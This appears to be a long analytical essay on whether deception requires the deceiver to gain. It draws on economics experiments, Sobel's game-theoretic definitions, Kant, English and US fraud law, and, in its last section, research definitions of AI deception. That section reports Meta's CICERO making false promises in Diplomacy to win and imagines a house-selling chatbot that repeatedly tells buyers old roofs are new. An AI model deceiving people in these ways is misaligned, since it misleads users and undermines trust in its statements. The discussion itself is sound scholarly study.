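Mara's case fits the receiver part of his definition surprisingly well. If the roof were new, Tom would lose the grant, so it would make sense for him to cut his offer, and the lie makes him think the roof is new. The problem is on Mara's side. Even if sellers have a tradition of lying about roofs, lower offers from buyers are not what has kept it going.

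Birch doesn't have to deny that she deceived Tom. He says that we think of deception in people as intentionally giving someone a false belief, but he is defining a technical term for the study of animal behaviour. He judges his definition by whether it helps biologists find and understand cases like the babblers', and he doesn't think it matters much if it departs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

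## How can an observer tell that someone meant to deceive when the attempt did not pay?

People often judge false statements by asking who gained from them, much as Artiga and Paternotte suggest that biologists can use gains and losses as clues. This works only if the speaker understood what she stood to gain. Mara didn't, though she lied on purpose when she told Tom there was a new roof. If her brother hears that the roof is old and that her statement cost her 15,000, he might reason that nobody lies in order to lose money and wrongly conclude that she was confused about the roof.

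Economists running an experiment can judge whether someone meant to deceive more easily than an outside observer can, because they set the payoffs themselves and can ask people what they expect.

### A game with two messages

Gneezy (2005), in *Deception: The Role of Consequences*, used a game in which only the sender knows what two options pay. The sender tells the receiver that either Option A or Option B will earn the receiver more money. The receiver, who has no other information, then picks an option for both of them. Option A is always better for the receiver and Option B for the sender, so recommending B is a lie.

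Gneezy found that senders lied more often when they had more to gain and when the receiver had less to lose. About 80% of the senders expected the receiver to follow their message, and a very similar share of receivers did, so as a group the senders predicted receivers' behavior well.

A sender may care about more than the money at stake. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception: The Role of Guilt*, argue that guilt can explain Gneezy's results. On this kind of theory, a person feels guilty to the extent that she thinks she is leaving someone with less than he expects. A sender who passes up a profitable lie may therefore have understood the payoffs and preferred to avoid guilt.

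Gneezy measured deception by how often senders sent the false message. That measure leaves out anyone who, like some of Vanberg's senders, tells the truth hoping the receiver won't believe it.

### Telling the truth in order to mislead

Sutter looked for such people in *Deception through telling the truth?!* (2007 working paper; journal article 2009). He ran Gneezy's three versions of the game in Jena with 285 pairs of players. While the receivers were deciding, he asked the senders which option they expected their receiver to choose, and how many receivers out of 100 they thought would follow the message.

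| Option A pays (sender, receiver) | Option B pays (sender, receiver) | Senders who lied | Senders who expected the receiver to choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5, €6 | €6, €5 | 44% | 67% |
| €5, €15 | €6, €5 | 35% | 61% |
| €5, €15 | €15, €5 | 59% | 89% |

About 95% of the liars expected the receiver to follow their message, so they were evidently trying to mislead him. But many of the truthful senders also expected him to choose Option B. In the last version, where €10 was at stake for each player, only 21% of truthful senders expected the receiver to follow their message. Sutter proposes that every sender who expects the receiver to choose B should count as a deceiver, whichever message she sends. This raises the share of deceivers by 20 to 30 percentage points.

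Suppose Dana plays the last version. She thinks only one receiver in three will follow her message, which is about the average guess of Sutter's senders who told the truth and expected the receiver to choose B. So she truthfully says that Option A will earn the receiver more, hoping he will choose Option B. If *f* is the chance that he follows the message, the truth earns her 5*f* + 15(1 − *f*) on average and a lie earns her 15*f* + 5(1 − *f*). The difference is 10(1 − 2*f*), so the truth earns her more than a lie if fewer than half of receivers follow the message.

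| Measure | Chance that the receiver follows | Truth earns | Lie earns | Gain from telling the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed benefit | 1/3 | €11.67 | €8.33 | +€3.33 |
| Actual expected benefit | 0.74 | €7.60 | €12.40 | −€4.80 |
| Realised benefit | (he follows) | €5 | €15 | −€10 |

The 0.74 is the share of Sutter's receivers who followed the message in this version. The last row assumes that Dana's receiver would also have followed a lie.

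Like Mara, Dana expected to gain but lost. She knew what each option paid, and she would have received €15 if the receiver had chosen B, but she was wrong about whether he would believe her. He did, and what he believed was true, so she only attempted to deceive him. Mara was wrong only about what Tom would do once he believed her. None of Sutter's senders could have made Mara's mistake, because he told them what every choice would pay.

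An observer who saw only what Dana said and what each player earned would think well of her, because she told the truth and got €5 while the receiver got €15.

### What the truthful senders had in mind

Sutter saw that a sender could tell the truth and expect the receiver to choose B without meaning to mislead him. She might tell the truth on principle, whatever she expects to happen. She might hope he will choose A but fear he will misread her, and be unwilling to lie to correct for that. Or she might think he will ignore the message.

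To find out how common these motives were, Sutter had teams of two or three people play the game, and filmed the sender teams as they talked. Of the 68 sender teams, 52 told the truth, and 37 of those expected the receiving team to choose B. On the tapes, 34 of the 37 said that the truth would earn them more because the other team wouldn't believe it. The other three told the truth because they didn't want to lie. Some teams noticed that the receivers might anticipate this reasoning, which would make lying better, and that the receivers might anticipate that too, and so on. Every team that reasoned this way ended up telling the truth.

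The tapes are unusually good evidence of intention because people had to give their reasons before they knew the result. But the tapes only recorded teams. Only 44% of sender teams expected the receivers to follow their message, compared with about 70% of individual senders, and a group that has to discuss its choice may be more likely to think of a strategy like this. So we can't infer that 34 in 37 individuals who gave the same answers had the same motive.

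### A second game

Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024), in *Who's the deceiver?*, also warn that people who have just tried to deceive a stranger may not be honest with the experimenter about it. A sender who lied can claim she expected the receiver to do the opposite, and one who told the truth to mislead can claim she expected him to trust her. Paying people for accurate answers might not help, since some would give up the payment to avoid looking like a cheat.

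Each sender therefore played two games. One was Gneezy's game, followed by Sutter's questions. In the other, the messages and payoffs were the same, but the receiver had no choice to make. If the sender said that Option B would earn the receiver more, both players got Option B. The sender had no reason to guess whether the receiver would trust her, so she could get the better payoff for herself only by lying.

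The study recruited 593 senders and 593 receivers online in the United States. Each sender played each game with a different partner and learned nothing about the first result before playing again. About half played the games in the opposite order, which made no significant difference to the results. A random draw decided which game counted for payment. The stakes were low, since a sender could gain at most 10 points, or 50 pence, by misleading someone.

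The two messages and the sender's stated expectation give eight combinations.

| Message in Gneezy's game | Option she says she expects him to choose | Message when it settles the payoff | Senders | Deceiver by Sutter's method? | Deceiver by the two-game method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | B | False | 41 | Yes | Yes |
| True | B | True | 27 | Yes | No |
| True | A | True | 177 | No | No |
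| True | A | False | 56 | No | Yes |
| False | A | True | 18 | No | No |
| False | A | False | 51 | No | Yes |
| False | B | False | 187 | Yes | Yes |
| False | B | True | 36 | Yes | Yes |

Sutter's method classifies 291 of the 593 senders (49.1%) as meaning to deceive, while the two-game method classifies 371 (about 62.5%) that way. The totals differ by only 80, but the two methods classify 134 senders differently. If the two-game method is right, Sutter's method wrongly includes 27 senders and misses 107.

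The 27 told the truth both times and merely doubted that anyone would believe them. They make up 40% of the truthful senders who expected the receiver to choose B, whereas only three of Sutter's 37 filmed teams, or 8%, had told the truth for its own sake. An observer can't distinguish these senders from Dana by asking what they expect, but can by having them play the second game, in which Dana would lie.

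The 107 include 51 senders who lied in Gneezy's game and said they had expected the receiver to do the opposite of what they advised, as if they had been trying to help him. When telling the truth was certain to help him, they lied again and took the money. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues conclude that most of them had made up an excuse. This seems plausible. When the study excluded senders who were completely uncertain about receivers or whose answers were inconsistent, the share of apparently helpful liars who lied again rose from 74% to 95%.

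The other 56 are harder to interpret. They told the truth in Gneezy's game, said they expected the receiver to believe it, and lied in the other game. They may have been hiding a plan like Dana's. Or they may have had a slight preference for honesty, enough to make them tell the truth when they couldn't tell what the receiver would do, but not when a lie was certain to pay. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues found no sign that uncertainty about the receiver affected which message people sent, but they admit that they can't fully separate the two explanations. Without these 56 people, the new method's count of deceivers falls to 315, or 53%, so they account for 70% of the increase over Sutter's method.

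The 36 people in the last row are also puzzling, since they lied when the lie might not work and told the truth when a lie was certain to pay. The study suggests that they regretted the lie and behaved better afterwards. That can't explain the 24 of them who played the games in the opposite order and so told the truth before they lied.

This method does not depend on what anyone earned in Gneezy's game, which is its main advantage for cases like Dana's. About 87% of the receivers followed the message, so most senders who told the truth in order to mislead probably failed, but the method still identifies them.

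The study uses an unusual definition of a deceptive intention, namely the aim of leaving the receiver with a worse outcome. This hardly matters in this game, because a receiver who falsely believes that B is better for him will choose it and earn less. But by this definition Ines, who lied to Tom for his own good, had no deceptive intention.

### Lies, deception, damage and bluffs

The economist Joel Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, keeps false beliefs and bad outcomes apart. He defines four terms for signalling games:

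- A message is a *lie* if it has an accepted meaning and the sender believes that what it means is false.
- It is *deceptive* if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another message she could have sent.
- It is *damaging* if another message would have led the receiver to act in a way that was better for him.
- An act is a *bluff* if it is deceptive and the sender would have done better with some other act had the receiver known the truth.

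"Further from the truth" has an exact meaning here. Let μ(· | *m*) be the receiver's beliefs after the message *m*. The message is deceptive if there is another message *n*, one that leaves the true state some probability, such that

μ(· | *m*) = *p* μ(· | *n*) + (1 − *p*)ρ

where *p* is less than 1 and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the true state no chance at all. In other words, sending *m* instead of *n* has the effect of mixing the receiver's beliefs with completely mistaken ones. Suppose Tom would have been 90% sure that the roof was old if Mara had said nothing, and is only 9% sure after her lie. His new beliefs are then one part what he would have believed anyway and nine parts certainty that the roof is new, so *p* is 0.1 and the lie is deceptive.

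Whether Mara lied depends only on what she believed about the roof. Whether she deceived Tom depends on how her words affected his beliefs, regardless of payoffs. The damage to Tom depends on his payoff.

Sobel assesses deception from the sender's point of view, using the effect she thinks her message will have. He notes that a sender may intend to deceive and fail if her beliefs differ from the receiver's. So for a mistaken sender, we can apply each definition twice, once to the effect she expected and once to the actual effect.

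| | Mara, as she expects | Mara, as it turns out | Dana, as she expects | Dana, as it turns out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deceptive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Damaging | Yes | No, if Tom still gets the grant | Yes | No |

Mara's mistake changes only the answer about damage, because she expected Tom to overpay and he may get a bargain instead. Dana's mistake also changes the answer about deception, because she was wrong about what her message would make the receiver believe.

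Bluffing is the only one of the four terms that refers to the sender's payoff, and it refers to the payoff she would get if the receiver knew the truth, not the one she actually gets. Sobel's example is a poker player who bets heavily on a poor hand. If her opponents could see her cards, they would call the bet and she would lose, so she would have done better not to make it. This holds whether or not the bluff works.

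Mara's lie is not a bluff by this definition. If Tom had known about the roof, he would have offered 300,000 whatever she said, so no other message would have got her more. Her loss is not the reason, since the lie would still not be a bluff if it had earned her 10,000. Sobel proves that there are no bluffs in the equilibrium of any game where messages don't directly affect payoffs. He also describes bluffs more loosely, as acts that deceive in order to benefit the sender, and in that sense Mara was bluffing, because she meant to benefit.

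Sobel does not define a term for messages that hurt their sender. He sees limited interest in studying such acts, since "presumably she would avoid them". A sender who understands the game would avoid them, but Mara's brother presumed the same about her and was misled.

### What an expected gain can show

Suppose Mara's brother starts out thinking she is as likely to have lied as to have honestly repeated her letting agent's mistake. Then he hears that she lost 15,000. She would have faced the same buyers either way, and 80% of them cut their offers when they hear about a new roof. The loss was equally likely whether she lied or was honest, so he should still think the chances are even.

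He could learn something from the loss if he knew that she understood her buyers. A seller who knows about the grant and wants the highest price is very unlikely to lie that the roof is new. If she says it is, she has probably made an honest mistake, though she may, like Ines, have another motive.

Finding out that Mara expected to make 7,500 would not help him much by itself, because she would have expected the same 7,500 if she had been honest. Her expectation explains why she brought up the roof, but it doesn't show whether she knew her claim was false. If he then finds a recent survey in her desk that gives the roof's age, the expected gain becomes much better evidence, because it explains why she would say something she knew to be untrue. Finding that she expected no gain wouldn't clear her either, since Petra expected her lie to cost her 15,000 and still meant Tom to believe it.

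Payoffs are much more useful for predicting what a group will do than for telling what one person meant. In Sutter's experiment, the share of liars rose from 35% to 59% when the sender's possible gain rose from €1 to €10 and the receiver's possible loss stayed at €10. But the 35% were willing to make someone else lose €10 to gain €1 themselves, and 41% told the truth when the possible gain was €10, most of them expecting the receiver not to act on it.

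The two-game method suggests that Mara's brother should look at what she does when she expects the truth to lose her money. Suppose the letting agent writes to say that there never was a builder, and Mara hasn't yet heard about the grant. An honest seller would tell Tom, even though she would expect it to lower his offer. Mara already knew, and she keeps quiet. But if she learns about the grant before the sale goes through, she can gain 15,000 by correcting herself. She will probably ring Tom straight away, and her brother may take the call as proof that she was honest from the start.

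## Does misjudging the gain change blame or legal liability?

In 1797 Immanuel Kant described a lie with much worse consequences than Mara's. A man is sheltering a friend when a murderer comes to the door and asks whether the friend is in the house. The man says no, not knowing that the friend has already slipped out. The murderer then meets the friend in the street and kills him.

According to Kant's *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, people might justly accuse the man of causing his friend's death. If he had told the truth as he knew it, neighbours might have caught the murderer searching the house. Kant concludes that anyone who lies, even out of kindness, must answer for the consequences, "however unforeseen they may have been". But if the man tells the truth and the murderer finds and kills the friend, Kant calls the harm an accident for which the man is not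 responsible.

Kant was replying to the French politician Benjamin Constant, who had argued that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant answered that a lie wrongs mankind in general, because it weakens people's trust in what others declare, and all contracts depend on that trust. Few readers have agreed, and Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, reports that interpreters have called the essay "grotesque" and "morally perverse".

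Kant's liar tells the murderer that his friend isn't in the house. Like Ibbieta's lie, this is true by accident, so strictly speaking he doesn't deceive the murderer about that. To get a completed deception that backfires, as Mara's does, we can change the case so that the friend is still in the cellar. The man says that his friend ran off towards the river, and the murderer believes him and goes there. The friend hears the murderer leave, climbs out of a window and takes the river path. Kant would presumably reach the same conclusion, since he holds liars responsible even for consequences they could not foresee.

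### When an honest answer goes wrong

Honest answers can have unforeseen results too. Suppose the friend has slipped out without the man knowing, and the man truthfully says he thinks his friend is upstairs. While the murderer is searching the bedrooms, the friend comes back and runs into him. If the man had lied, the murderer would have gone to look elsewhere. In both this story and Kant's, the man is wrong about where his friend is and his answer causes the murderer to meet his friend, but Kant would hold him responsible only in the story where he lies.

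Kant treats the cases differently because he thinks truthfulness is an unconditional duty. On his view, a man who has to answer is not free to choose what he says, so the harm that follows from a true answer is not his deed. A liar has broken that duty and is responsible for whatever happens next. But this reasoning assumes that lying to the murderer is wrong. Someone who thinks the man may lie, or ought to, has no reason to treat the two deaths differently, so Kant's story can't persuade them that the man should have told the truth.

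The story doesn't show that honesty is safer, either. Suppose that murderers find their victims nine times in ten after an honest answer and one time in ten after a lie. A man who lies then gives his friend the better chance, even if the murderer finds the friend anyway.

### Blame for the lie and blame for the result

We can blame a person for telling a lie or for its consequences. Whether the man at the door deserves blame for lying depends on whether the lie was wrong, given what he believed. Whether he deserves blame for his friend's death also depends on what he could have foreseen. If he had heard the back door bang a minute earlier and thought nothing of it, we might blame him for carelessness. But we could equally blame an honest man who ignored the same noise.

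Mara's lie may have hurt nobody except Mara, since Tom may get the house cheaply, but it doesn't follow that she deserves less blame. One way to test whether a mistake excuses someone is to imagine that her mistaken belief was true. When Mara passes on her letting agent's error in good faith, she believes the roof is new. If it had been, she would have told Tom the truth, so her mistake excuses her. When she lies, she believes a new roof will raise his offer. If she had been right, he would have paid 10,000 extra for a roof he didn't get, so this mistake doesn't excuse her. In Parfit's terms, her lie was wrong in the belief-relative sense.

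The man at the door passes the same test, at least for his friend's death. If he had been right about where his friend was and what the murderer would do, his friend would have lived. He and Mara both misjudged what a lie would achieve, but he was trying to save his friend, while she was trying to overcharge Tom. Mara owes Tom the truth and an apology, though she has nothing to repay if he got a bargain.

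### Two English offences

Section 15 of the *Theft Act 1968* made it a crime to dishonestly obtain another person's property "by any deception", intending to deprive them of it permanently. The maximum sentence was ten years. The deception had to be at least one of the reasons why the victim gave up the property, according to *Fraud* (2002) by the Law Commission, the public body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales.

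In the roof case, Tom pays Mara 285,000, but not because of her lie, since he would have paid 300,000 without it. So she hasn't obtained his money by deception, and under the 1968 Act she would probably have been guilty only of an attempt.

The old offence required the deceiver to get something, for herself or someone else, but not to end up better off. Suppose Tom drops out when he hears about the new roof, and Mara sells to Hal, who pays 285,000 only because he believes the same lie. She has obtained Hal's money by deception, even though she would have got 300,000 from Tom by being honest.

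Parliament repealed section 15 with effect from 15 January 2007. Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation if he intends it to bring a gain to himself or another, or to cause someone else a loss or a risk of loss. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. The UK Government's *Post-legislative Assessment of the Fraud Act 2006* (2022) confirms that nobody need actually gain or lose anything.

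Mara meant to make Tom pay 10,000 more. If a jury found her dishonest, she committed the full offence as soon as she told him about the roof. The table covers the case where she was dishonest and the buyer paid in cash.

| What happens | Does Mara deceive the buyer about the roof? | Theft Act 1968, section 15 | Fraud Act 2006, section 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom believes her and pays 285,000 instead of 300,000 | Yes | Attempt | Full offence |
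| Hal believes her and pays 285,000 because of the lie | Yes | Full offence | Full offence |
| Tom doesn't believe her and pays 300,000 | No | Attempt | Full offence |
| The roof turns out to be new, and Tom pays 310,000 | No | Attempt | Attempt |

### Why Parliament changed the test

The Law Commission considered keeping the requirement of an actual gain or loss, since a conviction for attempt would arguably reflect what a fraudster had done if his plan failed. But whether anyone has gained or lost can be debatable even when the defendant's intention is beyond doubt, and the Commission thought the answer had "little bearing on the gravity of the defendant's conduct". Mara, for example, received 285,000 from her sale to Hal, but she would have had 300,000 if she had been honest. Under the 2006 Act, a jury wouldn't have to decide whether that was a gain.

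The Commission also wanted a simpler law. Each of the eight deception offences had its own list of things that the defendant had to bring about, which allowed people to escape on technicalities. In *Preddy* (1996), the defendants had lied on mortgage applications. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that they had not obtained property belonging to another, because the lenders' payments had created new credits in the defendants' bank accounts that had never belonged to the lenders. Parliament had to add another offence to fill the gap. When the government consulted on the Commission's proposals, it repeated, according to Hansard (2004), that a general offence would be easier for juries and defendants to understand.

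The new offence also doesn't require deception. The committee behind the 1968 Act chose the word "deception" because it directs attention to what the offender does to the victim's mind. That focus caused trouble when payment cards became common. A shop assistant who knows that the card company will pay may not care whether the customer is entitled to use the card, so it is doubtful that she believes he is. The Commission points out that a machine has no mind and so can't believe anything. For these reasons it recommended an offence that depends on what the defendant represents, whether or not anyone believes it.

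### Suing for deceit

A buyer could also sue Mara for deceit. In the leading case, a tramway company could use steam power only if the Board of Trade consented. Its directors stated in a prospectus that it had the right to use steam, and Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused consent for most of the line, the company closed, and Peek sued.

In *Derry v Peek* (1889), Peek lost in the House of Lords because the directors he sued had honestly believed what they said. Someone suing for deceit must prove that the defendant made a false statement knowing it was false, not believing it was true, or recklessly not caring whether it was true. An honest belief held on poor grounds is not fraud, although the poor grounds can be evidence of fraud.

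The speaker's motive doesn't matter in this action. Mara couldn't defend herself by pointing out that she had lied against her own interests, nor could Ines by saying she meant well. But the victim must have suffered a loss. Lord Halsbury repeated the old rule that "fraud without damage" gives no right to sue.

In *Peek v Derry* (1887), the Court of Appeal said that damages depend on how much worse off the claimant is than if he had never entered into the transaction. By that measure, Tom has probably lost nothing if he buys the house for 285,000 and still gets the grant. His claim would then fail, even though Mara knowingly lied to him.

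Hal might do better. Suppose he is too late for the grant, and the house with its old roof is worth only 270,000 to anyone who can't get the grant. He is 15,000 worse off than if he had never bought it, and he could claim that amount from Mara. Lying would then have cost her 30,000, with 15,000 in damages and 15,000 from losing Tom's offer.

The law partly agrees with Kant here. The directors' own lawyers told the House of Lords that a defendant in a fraud case must bear all the consequences of his statement, and that these "may be very extensive". But a court would make Mara pay only for harm to a particular person. Kant rejected the legal definition of a lie, which included injury to another person, because he thought a lie wronged mankind even when it left no individual worse off.

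### *Kousisis* and the victim's loss

American prosecutors have also had to ask whether a lie that costs its victim nothing can be fraud. Stamatios Kousisis and the company Alpha Painting and Construction won work from Pennsylvania's transport department by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business the department had approved. According to the law firm Dorsey, they bought nothing from that business and only passed cheques and invoices through it. Prosecutors won convictions for wire fraud, a federal crime that covers schemes to get money or property by deception using electronic communications.

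The defendants argued that they had not tried to cause the department economic loss. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld their convictions. According to SCOTUSblog's *Kousisis v. United States*, the Court held that someone who uses materially false pretences to bring a victim into a transaction can be guilty of federal fraud without seeking to cause economic loss.

*Kousisis* is about the victim's loss, not whether a deceiver has to gain anything, so it doesn't settle how to treat a liar who loses money by her own lie. But under that decision, if Mara had emailed the lie to Tom in the United States, she couldn't defend herself just by showing that the house was worth what he paid. Prosecutors would still have to prove that she was trying to get his money and that her lie was material.

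Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Broadens Wire Fraud Liability to Include Fraudulent Inducement* (2025) reports that the Court quoted an earlier decision under which materiality depends on "the effect on the likely or actual behavior of the recipient". That wording does not require the effect to be the one the liar wanted, so a lie that makes a buyer lower his offer might be as material as one that makes him raise it.

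Some justices were uneasy about how far the majority had gone. Howe describes two of the separate opinions in *Court upholds federal fraud conviction*. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that prosecutors and courts could become "morality police" who punish harmless lies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result, but only because a person who promises one thing and delivers something materially different can't defend himself by saying the two are worth the same.

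Loss can still affect the punishment. The appeals court upheld the convictions but told the trial court to recalculate the loss used for sentencing, according to the extract in Ballotpedia's *Kousisis v. United States*.

### What a legal test is for

Gorsuch was worried about which lies the state should punish. Legislators and judges have to decide that, and they also have to consider what a prosecutor can prove. Someone who only wants to know whether Mara deceived Tom doesn't need to answer either question.

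In English law, the requirement of an intended gain or loss helps to limit punishment. The Law Commission describes fraud as "essentially an economic crime", and its draft Bill covered only gains and losses of money or other property. Petra lied to spare herself embarrassment. She wasn't trying to get money for anyone or to make Tom lose any, so she probably didn't commit fraud, but she did deceive him. Ines is harder to classify, because she meant Tom to save 15,000, which might count as a gain for "another". But a jury probably wouldn't call her dishonest. We shouldn't have to settle either of those legal questions to find out whether she deceived her friend.

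Gains also matter in law because they are easier to see than losses. Four of the people the Commission consulted objected to punishing dishonest gains that harm nobody. The Commission replied that such gains often do cause harm that is hard to trace, as when insider dealing costs many people in a market a little each. It called the gain "the obvious and visible symptom" of such conduct. That gives investigators a good reason to look for a gain, but it doesn't make gaining part of what deception is.

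The wording of the old offence also suggests that a person can deceive someone without getting anything from them. Section 15 applied to a person who "by any deception dishonestly obtains property", and it would hardly have needed to mention obtaining if deceiving already involved it. The Law Commission likewise writes of a defendant who "deceives the victim but fails to obtain the desired benefit", which describes Mara.

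## How do definitions of AI deception treat a system that is wrong about what serves its goals?

A jury deciding whether Mara committed fraud can assume that she believes and wants things, but people disagree about whether a chatbot does. Some AI researchers have therefore defined deception without mentioning intention, while others have tried to define intention in a way that applies to software.

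*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. The survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) requires the victim's response to bring the sender an "actual or potential" gain. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors, 2023) requires intention, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates that definition in three clauses.

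| | Park and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | *Honesty Is the Best Policy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the victim believe? | Something false | Something that differs from what the sender believes | Something false |
| What must the victim do? | Nothing | Act rationally on the belief | Make a decision that the sender intentionally causes |
| What must the sender believe? | Nothing | Something that differs from what the victim believes | Anything except the false claim |
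| Must the sender gain? | No, but the false beliefs must be a means to some outcome other than the truth | Yes, actually or potentially | No |

Chen and colleagues don't require the victim's belief to be false. On their definition, Ibbieta seems to have deceived his interrogators about where Gris was. He thought Gris was with his cousins, but they came to think, correctly, that Gris was in the cemetery, and they spared Ibbieta's life, at least for the time being.

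### A means to some other outcome

One of Park and colleagues' main examples is CICERO, a system Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and conquest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. England believed the promise, and CICERO won the game easily.

Suppose the same lie had backfired, as Mara's did. England believes CICERO's promise, decides that its home waters are safe, and sends its fleet south. The fleet captures a French port, and CICERO loses the game as a result. If deception requires that the false belief actually promote the outcome the system pursues, CICERO didn't deceive England.

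But Park and colleagues probably don't mean this. They are interested in regular patterns of behaviour that come from "optimizing for a different outcome than merely producing truth". Training a system to win games can produce a habit of making false promises, and the habit still comes from that training even in a game where it backfires. CICERO would therefore have deceived England, much as Leo deceives his viewers with a line that no longer sells houses.

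The word "systematic" causes more difficulty. If an AI system told a new kind of lie only once, there might be no pattern, and the same is true of Mara's lie about the roof. Park and colleagues say that what matters for reducing risk is whether a system shows patterns of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human. People call a human deceptive for a single lie, so it would be natural to treat the pattern as evidence that a false belief was no accident, rather than as part of what deception is.

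Park and colleagues' definition also includes some cases that look like honest mistakes. Language models learn by imitating human writing, and they sometimes repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. Park and colleagues count this as deception because imitating text is an outcome other than telling the truth. But many of the people who wrote down these misconceptions believed them, and a model that repeats them without any sign of knowing better resembles Steffi, who told Paul there was no philosophy talk because she thought there wasn't one.

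### What is a potential gain?

Chen and colleagues base their definition on biologists' work on animal signals, so it requires a gain. The gain can be short-term or long-term, direct or indirect, and actual or potential. Mara's lie lost her 15,000, so whether she deceived Tom depends on what "potential" means.

| What "a potential gain" could mean | Does Mara's lie have one? |
|---|---|
| This buyer could have paid more because of the lie, given his real plans | No, Tom was certain to cut his offer |
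| Some buyer she could have met would have paid more | Yes, one in five |
| The lie makes money on average, given how buyers really behave | No, it loses 10,000 |
| She expects to make money from it | Yes, 7,500 |

Under the second meaning, the condition would rule out almost nothing. For nearly any false statement, including an honest mistake, there is somebody who would respond in a way that suited the speaker.

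The fourth meaning gives the most natural answer about Mara, but it requires us to know what the sender expects. Chen and colleagues want to avoid assumptions about a system's intentions, but they already compare the victim's belief with the sender's, so they need to know some of the sender's beliefs anyway. A researcher who can find out what a system believes about a roof can perhaps also find out what it believes about house buyers.

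The third meaning best fits how they distinguish deception from hallucination, the usual word for a language model's unintended fabrications. They accept that a hallucination can benefit a system by luck, as when nonexistent references impress users. A false output counts as deception only if it also shows three signs of strategy: it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it affects the system's payoff by changing what the receiver believes and does.

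A system that is wrong about its payoffs can fail the first of these tests. Suppose a chatbot that sells houses was trained in Nora's town, where most buyers pay extra for a new roof, and now works in Mara's, where most buyers pay less for one. It keeps telling buyers that old roofs are new, and they keep believing it. The false statement still recurs and affects what buyers offer, but it is no longer most common where it is most useful, as it was during training. Whether the chatbot is deceiving buyers then depends on whether the test applies to its training or its present work, which the formal definition doesn't specify.

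### Did Mara intend Tom to believe her?

Sahbane and colleagues restate a definition under which one agent deceives another about a claim if the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second has a false belief about the claim, and the first doesn't believe the claim.

They illustrate this with a small war game. A signaller is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise. It can defend its position or retreat. An opponent sees what it does and wants to attack only if it is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent holds off and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which for a weak signaller is retreating. If the opponent attacks when the signaller retreats and holds off when it defends, a weak signaller gets 1 for retreating and 2 for defending. If the opponent were certain to hold off, the weak signaller would do better to retreat and get 3. It therefore defends to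 prevent an attack, and deceives the opponent about its strength.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) develop this idea of intention in detail in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been sure to cause the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He knows that he will destroy the car but doesn't intend to, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

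To apply this to the roof case, we need to know what Mara would get from lying, from keeping silent, and from keeping silent if Tom were going to believe the roof was new anyway.

| Average price | On Mara's beliefs | On the actual chances |
|---|---|---|
| She lies | 307,500 | 290,000 |
| She keeps silent | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| She keeps silent, but Tom believes in the new roof anyway | 307,500 | 290,000 |

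The formal definition compares two of these prices:

E[*U* if she lies] ≤ E[*U* if she keeps silent, with *Y* fixed]

Here *U* is the price Mara gets, E is an average weighted by probability, and *Y* is a set of outcomes, each fixed at the value the lie would have given it. Mara intends the outcomes in *Y* if the inequality is true for that set but not for any smaller set.

Given Mara's beliefs, the inequality is false if we fix nothing, because 307,500 is more than 300,000. If we fix Tom's false belief, both sides are 307,500, so the inequality is true. Mara therefore intends Tom to have that belief.

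If we use the actual chances, the inequality is again true when we fix Tom's belief, because both sides are 290,000. But it is also true when we fix nothing, because 290,000 is less than 300,000. The smallest set that makes it true is therefore the empty set, so Mara intends nothing by her lie. Silence was already the better choice, so on this model nothing the lie achieved could be her reason for telling it.

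That can't be right. An agent's reasons depend on how the world seems to it, so the model has to use the agent's own probabilities. Ward and colleagues make the same point with an example in which using the facts adds an intention the agent didn't have, rather than removing one it did have, as in Mara's case. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In a model based on the facts, hitting the pedestrian achieves exactly what Louis wants, so it looks intentional. In Louis's own model, the pedestrian is a stranger, so hitting him is not intentional.

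Ward and colleagues also adopt the principle that "Intent is not dependent on success", from Hal Ashton's work on defining intent for algorithms. They say their definition satisfies this principle because it depends on the agent's own model of the world.

### Testing for intention without knowing the beliefs

Researchers can't simply read an AI system's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test, in which researchers arrange for an outcome to happen anyway and see whether the system then acts differently. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests the first answer was meant to get him to call for help.

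The test seems to work for Mara too. If Tom already believed that the roof was new when he arrived, she would have no reason to lie about it. Her silence would show that she had been trying to give him that belief, even though it would cost her money.

Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their main definition, but only for an agent that always makes the best choice however the circumstances change, and that picks one option over another only when the first serves its goals strictly better. Mara is not such an agent, because she lies when silence would serve her goals better. An observer who assumed that she always chose the best option would have to conclude that she wanted a lower price, and would mistake her for Ines.

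### Tom's belief and Tom's offer

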